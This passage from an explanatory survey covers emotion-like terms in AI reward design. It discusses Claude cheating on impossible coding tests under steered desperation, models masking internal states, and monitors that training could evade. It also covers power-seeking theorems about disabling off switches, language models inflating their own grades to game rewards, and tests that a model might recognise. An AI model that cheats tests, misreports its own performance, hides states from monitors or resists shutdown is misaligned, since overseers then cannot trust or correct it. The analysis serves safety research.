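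The researchers explain this partly by word choice. Words that typically begin a compliant reply, such as "sure", lie in a different region of the two axes from words such as "sorry". Steering therefore changes how likely each opening is, and the model continues in line with the opening it produced. Some apparent effects of mood may therefore be effects on vocabulary, though this seems a less complete explanation for cheating that takes many steps of reasoning.

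### Rewarding a calm appearance

Anthropic suggests that strengthening representations of calm, or teaching models not to associate failed tests with desperation, could make models less likely to write code that cheats. A designer might try rewarding replies that sound calm. But if a model earns 1 for passing the tests and 0.2 for calm text, and the tests are impossible to pass honestly, it earns 1.2 by cheating in a calm tone and only 0.2 by calmly admitting that it failed.

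| What the model does | Sounds frustrated | Sounds calm |
|---|---|---|
| Admits that the task is impossible | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cheats | 1 | 1.2 |

Cheating still earns 1 more than honesty in either tone, so the bonus doesn't discourage it, and cheating calmly earns the most. If training changed the wording but left the desperation in place, the model would cheat as often as before and show fewer signs of it. The researchers did not train Claude this way, so this is an inference from the reward and from the steering results, in which the model cheated while sounding composed.

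Anthropic's researchers also warn that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations intact and teach it to mask them, a form of deception that could spread to other behaviour. They would prefer models that show these states openly. They also propose changing the emotional patterns at their source by including more examples of resilience and composure in the pretraining text.

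However, concealment is not inevitable. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) found in *Gemma Needs Help* that Google's Gemma often expressed despair when users kept rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. They trained it to favour the calmer reply in each of 280 pairs, which cut highly frustrated replies from 35 to 0.3 per cent with no loss on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

The internal signs of distress fell too. Soligo and colleagues estimated emotion from how strongly the activations pointed to about 1,200 emotion words. By the end of the first turn in one frustrated conversation, anger in the original model averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal. When the retrained model processed the same text, neither anger nor sadness exceeded 0.2. Retraining a few layers near the middle worked well, but retraining only the last 20 layers did not, even though that would have been enough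 to change the wording.

This is good evidence that training on displayed calm can reduce more than the frustration a model displays, at least in this model. But the measure could miss a state that the model does not connect with emotion words, and the evaluations scored frustration rather than cheating. The training also did not teach Gemma to recover from frustration. When the researchers gave it a very frustrated reply to continue, 38 per cent of its continuations were still highly frustrated. The calm examples were not always calm, and one that the automated judge had scored 0 for frustration included the words "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". Soligo and colleagues warn that more capable models might learn to hide such states, and recommend checking that the internal signs match what a model expresses.

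### Watching for desperation

Anthropic proposes monitoring the emotion directions during training and use. A spike in desperation or panic could prompt a closer look at the model's behaviour. Desperation can arise in many situations, so monitoring it might catch problems that a list of specific bad behaviours would miss. It could also catch cheating that a reader would overlook because the model's text sounds calm.

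Such a monitor would raise false alarms, because the "desperate" direction also became active when Claude read the executive's pleading emails and when it noticed during an ordinary coding session that it was using up its token budget. Williams reports that the researchers found no separate set of directions for the assistant's own emotions, so a high reading does not show whose desperation the model is representing.

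If a designer used the monitor's reading to penalise desperation in the reward, training would favour anything that lowered the reading, including a change that moved the same information to activations the monitor does not measure. The designer could then lose the warning without removing the problem. This too is an inference, but it is a reason to keep the monitor out of the reward.

A larger internal change can be less dangerous than a smaller one. In Usman's smallest model, the message about an urgent system failure shifted the activations furthest from their calm state, but only 3 of 20 replies showed signs of a shortcut. The message that permitted shortcuts shifted the activations least, yet 11 replies showed such signs.

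## Comparing the cases: power-seeking, reward hacking and design choices

The table compares the eight cases. Most entries in the fourth column are deductions from the reward formula, because few teams trained their agents long enough for the agents to find the easiest way to increase the reward.

| Affect term | Formula in words | What agents did | Cheapest way to raise the number | Strength of the evidence |
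|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control as familiarity | 1 minus novelty | Fed well with tuned weights, badly when rewarded for control alone | Circle a well-known loop | Many trials in small grids, which could not separate control from dislike of novelty |
| Relief of bodily needs | Fall in distance from set points | Ate until satisfied, then stopped | Reset the reading of the need | Exact result for the formula, simulations that match some animal data |
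| Predicted human arousal | Estimate from recordings of people | Drove cautiously, recklessly or like the people recorded, depending on the formula | Find situations that the predictor gets wrong | Several games and a driving simulator, often with few runs |
| Coping potential | Share of known threats out of view | Gave up the better goal to avoid lava | Turn away from the threat | 30 runs per condition in one two-goal world |
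| Potency in BayesAct | Minus the squared distance from a role's usual ratings | Matched its tone to the person | Reinterpret who the people are | Simulations and a pilot with 20 people |
| Empowerment | Information that actions carry about later states | Favoured junctions and movable boxes | Stand beside a dial with many settings | Exact calculations in small worlds, little on complex ones |
| User's emotion | Simulated user's final mood | Empathised more and excused more people at fault | Flatter the user | Controlled experiments, mostly on one small model |
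| Emotion directions in Claude | No emotion term in the reward | Cheated more when steered towards desperation | None, since nothing rewards the state | Steering experiments on one model |

### Five formulas for control

Readers can't infer the entries in the table below from the word "control". Moerland and colleagues compared six agents with appraisals, and the five that had a term for control or power each calculated it differently. Their comparison covers how the programs compute the term, so the right-hand column is a deduction about what would happen if a designer added it to the reward.

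| Control is high when | What rewarding it would encourage |
|---|---|
| The agent has visited the state often | Keeping to familiar ground |
| There are no obstacles | Moving to open space, or clearing things away |
| The agent has succeeded more often than it has failed | Choosing easy tasks |
| A more valuable state is close | Waiting beside something valuable |
| Choosing an action removes much of the uncertainty | Looking for things that respond predictably |

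Only the last formula, from Kim and Kwon (2010), measures what the agent's own choices change, so it is related to empowerment. A robot could score highly on the other four while having very little influence. For example, it might sit next to a charger in an empty room it knows well, having attempted only jobs it could not fail.

### Control as an end and as a means

A robot rewarded for empowerment seeks control for its own sake, while one rewarded only for cleaning may still seek it as a means, for example by disabling its off switch so it can finish the floor.

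In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) worked out when control is useful as a means to other goals. They proved that in worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. "Most" here means only that, across all the ways of reassigning any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the alternative.

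Suppose the cleaning robot starts on its dock and can stay forever on the dock, on the floor or switched off. It can never leave the off state. It maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so the time it takes to reach a place doesn't matter. We can assign the rewards 0, 1 and 2 to the three states in six ways. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, so the best policy never switches the robot off in the other four. If the robot had 99 places to stay besides being off, switching off would be best in only 1 out of 100 assignments.

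Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward an agent could get from there, across many possible reward functions, excluding the reward of the state it is already in. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the off state has a power of 0.5, because the robot can get only that state's reward. The dock has a power of 0.75, because the robot can choose the highest of three rewards, which is 0.75 on average.

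The theorem covers only agents that follow an optimal policy in a fully observable world with a finite number of states. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises average reward. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that give enough weight to future reward would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

Later work relaxed the assumption of optimality. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the tendency extends to many other ways of making decisions, provided changing the agent's target can redirect its behaviour. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered an agent that first encounters an off switch after training. Its training rewards fit many possible goals, which assign the same value to everything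 the agent has seen but different values to being off. If the agent has learned one of these goals at random, it will probably avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats power-seeking as established wherever researchers can currently prove or measure it, while stressing that the original theorem applies to most reward functions, not all.

### What the theorems leave open

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes what follows from these theorems. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that many agents would pursue power strongly enough to permanently disempower humanity. The theorem makes a much weaker claim, mainly about avoiding shutdown. In Turner's sense of power, an agent that wants to save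 whales has more power when it is better placed to save them.

Thorstad also argues that a designer could get round the result by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If the cleaning robot had its dock, its floor, an off state and a Dreamland of 97 states, the highest reward would fall in Dreamland in 97 out of 100 assignments. By the same reasoning as before, most robots would go there and stay. If a sophisticated agent would see all those states as much the same, as someone might object, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support too.

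Thorstad's third objection is that reassigning rewards tells us little about how a real agent will turn out. A person who helps an old lady across the street would rob her if we swapped the values of the two outcomes, but that does not mean the person was close to becoming a robber. Neither upbringing nor training assigns values at random. Krakovna and Kramar's result answers part of this objection, because training leaves open how an agent will respond to new situations. But the result still requires an assumption about which of the goals compatible with training the agent will learn, and Thorstad's objection is strongest against that assumption.

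Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies in part to an earlier draft of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney imagines an agent with randomly chosen goals that picks the option with the highest expected value and breaks ties at random. Suppose it can enter a building with only a dock, or one with the same dock and a floor to clean. It chooses the second building if it prefers the floor, and picks a building at random if it prefers the dock. Assuming it never values the dock and the floor exactly equally, it chooses the second building three times out of four. If a resource such as money improves an agent's prospects whatever its goal, the agent will almost certainly choose to have more of it.

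So power is useful for most goals in at least a minimal sense. But Tarsney also proves that this often doesn't let us predict what an agent will do, because most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and we can't rank the options by power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, we can't say whether a better battery or a set of keys would give a robot more power unless we know what it is trying to do. The prediction becomes more reliable for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Tarsney remains unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves.

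Turner has also become more sceptical. In May 2023, Turner added a note to an earlier blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. In the same note, Turner says that the paper with Tadepalli treats reward functions more realistically.

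### What an affect term adds

Much of this dispute is about what we can predict without knowing an agent's reward. A designer who adds an affect term has specified part of the reward, so we can check directly whether that part favours power. This check doesn't tell us whether training will produce an agent that pursues that reward.

Suppose all the dirt is in one of nine locked rooms and the robot starts in a tenth room, which is open. Each key carries an effort penalty of 0.5, and the reward for cleaning is far larger. Add a sense-of-control term that gives a reward of w × log₂(number of rooms the robot can enter) at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent gain of 1 per step has a total value of 10. If we ignore the time it takes to fetch the keys, the robot maximizes its total reward by collecting the following number of keys.

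| Weight w on control | Keys collected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 9 |

The robot needs only one key to earn the task reward, but the control term also rewards it for getting every other key it can obtain with little enough effort, including keys to rooms it will never clean.

An empowerment term also gives an agent a reason to care how many ways it can count sheep in Dreamland, because 1,000 states that it can choose between freely are worth log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits. An agent that seeks options as a means has no such reason. Thorstad's trick would work on the agent rewarded for empowerment, just as the dial with 100 settings did. That agent would be harmless in doing no work, but it would still be troublesome because it would lose all its reward if somebody switched it off.

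Other affect terms can weaken an existing incentive to stay on. In Turner's model, the off state gives a reward at every step like any other state, so adding the same constant to every state's reward makes no difference. Krakovna and Kramar instead assume that an agent visits the off state only once, while other states can keep giving rewards. In that case, a term that is always positive, such as familiarity, adds a reason to stay on, while a term that is never positive, such as deflection or the coping penalty, adds a reason not to. The same robot could therefore have both kinds of reason, and the weights would determine which is stronger.

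Empowerment is the only term in the first table that directly rewards having more options. Set points for bodily needs and potency favour defending what the agent already has. Familiarity and coping potential favour retreat in the worlds researchers have tried, although an agent that could destroy threats might raise its coping potential that way. A reward for the user's mood favours influence over the user, which can be a form of power even when the agent gains no other options.

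### Tampering with an internal signal

A task reward often depends on something outside the agent, such as the number of prey it has caught. Affect terms mostly depend on what the agent perceives, remembers or predicts, so the agent has more ways to raise its reward without improving anything. It can look away from a threat, change its beliefs about who people are, or press a button that resets its needs.

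Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, proved that tampering of this kind is the best choice in every situation under three conditions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can always take an action that makes the measured reward 1, and honest work never earns more than some limit below 1. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always tampers earns a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If honest work earns at most 0.8 per step, an agent that works honestly for one step and then always tampers earns at most 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8.

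These conditions are strong, and affect terms often don't meet them because an affect term is only part of the reward. Suppose honest cleaning earns 1 in task reward and 0.6w from an affect term, where w is the term's weight. Tampering earns w but stops the robot from cleaning, so it earns more than honest cleaning only if 0.4w is greater than 1, which means a weight above 2.5. But if the robot can tamper while it cleans, for instance by turning its camera away from a threat, tampering earns more at any positive weight. A designer should worry most about signals that an agent can fake without interrupting its work.

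Africa and Ting also tested two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news stories in one sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. In another, it graded itself but its reward came from an outside measure. In a third, it gave no grade and its reward again came from the outside measure.

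When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the outside score stayed near 0.05. When the outside score set the reward, that score was about 0.20. Llama's grades exceeded the outside scores by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so the model was already badly overconfident and the incentive made this worse. The gap was smaller where the right answer was clearer, at about 0.20 for film reviews.

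Mistral kept 75 per cent accuracy in arithmetic while inflating the grades it gave itself. This fits the calculation above, because a model can give itself full marks after a correct answer as easily as after a wrong one.

The experiment is good evidence that a self-reported score should not set the reward of models like these, but it covers only two fairly small models and a very simple form of tampering. More capable models might not tamper, or might do so less obviously. Africa and Ting also warn that a model could inflate its grades even when they do not affect its reward, if it infers that people use them to decide whether to deploy it. Their proof concerns the best policy, which training may not find, as happened with the agents that had a free button to reset their needs.

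### Set points

Set points prevent escalation, but the designer has to know the right level, and the agent has a reason to defend it.

Adding a constant to the reward can also change what the agent does. Moerland and colleagues describe agents that compute their well-being as a constant K minus the drive, which is the distance from the set points. Suppose a designer uses well-being as the reward and the drive stays at 4. With K = 10, the agent earns 6 at every step and has a reason to keep running, but with K = 0 and the same set points, it loses 4 at every step and has a reason to stop. Basing the reward on the change in drive avoids this problem because K cancels out.

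Some designs also let an agent learn to give more weight to needs that are hard to meet. This helps it start looking for scarce resources early, but would also make it defend them more strongly.

### Potential-based forms for intrinsic rewards

The classic potential-based form does not fit terms such as novelty, which depend on the agent's history. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) extended it to such rewards in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the method as giving the agent intrinsic reward as usual, then subtracting the accumulated intrinsic reward at the last step of the episode.

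Suppose an agent earns novelty rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in its first three steps, and the episode ends at the fourth. With a discount factor of 0.9, these rewards are worth 0.5 + 0.27 + 0.162 = 0.932 at the start. The program subtracts 0.932/0.9³ = 1.28 at the last step, which is worth −0.932 at the start, so the total is zero, as it is for every other route through the episode. The agent therefore can't gain overall by collecting novelty, but the early feedback can still help it learn.

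*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) tested its method in two small worlds, one with a locked door and one with a cliff. The method kept agents from settling on a worse policy and could also speed up learning. The paper concludes that an agent that has reached an optimal policy cannot "hack" a potential-based reward.

The guarantee does not cover an agent that is still learning, and it requires episodes that end. In a long episode, the final subtraction may be large and come thousands of steps after the behaviour that caused it, which could make it hard for the agent to learn from. An agent that could end the episode before the subtraction would keep its novelty rewards, so the program has to apply the subtraction however the episode ends, including when the agent is switched off.

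Bahrpeyma examines further difficulties that modern training methods create. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later. If the program has changed its measure of novelty in the meantime, the stored rewards may no longer cancel. Like any potential-based term, this one also cannot make a robot stay cautious once it has learned its task.

### Bonuses that shrink or fade

A designer can also cap a bonus or fade it out during training, but a habit may survive the reward that produced it.

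*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the study of agents near lava, tested this for seven reward or training settings. Agents that had been collecting bonuses at a checkpoint or on a "drug" tile stopped checking or using the drug entirely once the researcher removed the bonus. Among agents that kept the bonus, the checking rate was 0.23, and the drug users spent 68 per cent of their time on the tile.

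Other habits persisted. Agents penalised for every movement had stopped moving forward altogether, and after the penalty was removed, only 20 per cent of their actions were forward steps. Agents that had learned with a low discount factor kept taking a small nearby reward even after the researcher restored the normal factor. These results and those from the avoidant agents suggest that fading works better for a bonus that draws an agent somewhere than for a penalty that keeps it away. Each group had only five agents, so the exact rates are uncertain.

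### Weights chosen by an outside measure

Choosing the weights by an outside measure, as Sequeira's group did with the predator's fitness, can catch reward hacking that nobody foresaw.

The search takes a lot of computation, though. Singh's group evaluated tens of thousands of reward functions for one small grid world, and nobody could train a large language model that many times. A designer with a large model would have to choose among a handful of weights, or test them on smaller models and hope the results carry over. The search can also exploit flaws in the outside measure. If the designer scores a companion chatbot by how often people return to it, the search will favour weights that make people dependent on it, even though the chatbot never receives the score.

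### Emotion as a display

The designer can avoid most of these incentives by keeping emotion out of the reward and showing it to people instead. In *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, Broekens and Chetouani (2021) proposed that robots express emotions derived from their temporal-difference errors, so that the people teaching them can see how the learning is going.

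In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) developed a signal of this kind, which they call Insight. They began with 816 statements by people who had watched learning agents. Many observers took exploration for random movement, or decided that a robot that kept failing was not learning. Insight is the average size of the last five temporal-difference errors, ignoring their signs. Errors of 1, −0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.2)/5 = 0.34.

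They tested it on a simulated cleaning robot in an 8 × 8 grid with two patches of dirt, an exit and some vases. The robot earned 0.5 for each patch and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. Insight rose sharply early in training, before the robot's performance visibly improved, so a teacher who saw this rise might be more patient with a robot that seemed to be failing. Insight faded as the robot's estimates settled, although it continued for a while after the robot's behaviour stopped changing.

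The signal was highest when the robot broke a vase, because the robot learned to avoid vases and so never got used to the penalty. Hilpert and colleagues compare this to trauma and suggest the signal could help people find out why a robot avoids a place. But a teacher could easily mistake the signal for an "Aha!" moment.

It could also stay high when the robot is learning nothing. Suppose a square at the end of the robot's route gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. Even after the robot's estimate settles at about 0.5, every visit gives an error of about 0.5. This is a deduction from the formula. It resembles the noisy-television problem, except that it misleads the person watching rather than the robot.

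The obvious drawback of a display is that it does not help the robot learn by itself. Hilpert and colleagues also warn that people might trust an expressive robot too much, or that designers could use signs of distress to get more feedback from them. They have not yet tested whether people understand Insight or teach better with it. If the robot learns from its teacher's feedback, the display can become part of the reward again. If teachers praise the robot more when Insight is high, it would be rewarded for seeking out surprises.

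### Tests for hidden dispositions

An agent that does its task well may still have a disposition that the task doesn't reveal. For example, a robot rewarded for both cleaning and empowerment may behave like any other cleaning robot as long as cleaning brings more reward than seeking empowerment. A tester can look for such dispositions by changing the situation and comparing the agent's behaviour with what the reward formula predicts. The predictions below assume that the agent has learned its best policy and can foresee the consequences of its actions.

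| Test | Reward for familiarity | Penalty for low coping potential | Reward for approaching a set point | Reward for empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all the dirt, so that there is no task reward to earn | Circles a known route | Goes where it sees no threats, or faces away from them | Keeps its level steady, then does little | Goes to a junction or a dial |
| Open a door to a new, empty room | Stays where it is | Enters if that hides a threat | Ignores it | Moves within reach of the room |
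| Offer more of a resource than it needs | Ignores it | Ignores it, unless it helps against threats | Refuses the excess | Takes it if it allows more actions |
| Let it disable an off switch that people sometimes use | Disables it | Leaves it alone, and may use it to escape a threat | Depends on how the program scores being off | Disables it |

Every test needs a second agent that learned the same task without the affect term. A cleaning robot may disable its off switch just to finish cleaning, so only the difference between the two agents is evidence about the term. The tester can measure the strength of the disposition by deducting task reward for the action and finding the largest deduction each agent will accept. If the robot trained without the term accepts a loss of at most 1 unit to disable the switch and the robot trained with it accepts 5, the term probably accounts for most of the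 difference.

The test must also be able to show a difference, which the three-dimensional test of the coping penalty could not. To detect avoidance, a tester would need to offer a risk that ordinary agents accept.

Only one scenario in the experiments on these eight cases, the fictional company in which Claude learned that another system would replace it, gave an agent the chance to resist being shut down. The predictions about off switches therefore remain untested for most affect terms. They would be easy to test in a grid world but harder to test with a language model, which might recognise the test and behave differently.

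An agent's internal activations may not reveal its disposition either. In the study of agents near lava, the researcher gave the trained agents the same observations and compared their activations with those of a healthy agent, on a scale where 1 means the two have the same structure. The checking agents scored 0.56, the manic agents 0.75 and the avoidant agents 0.87. The avoidant agents were therefore the most similar to the healthy agent, yet their behaviour was much harder to correct.
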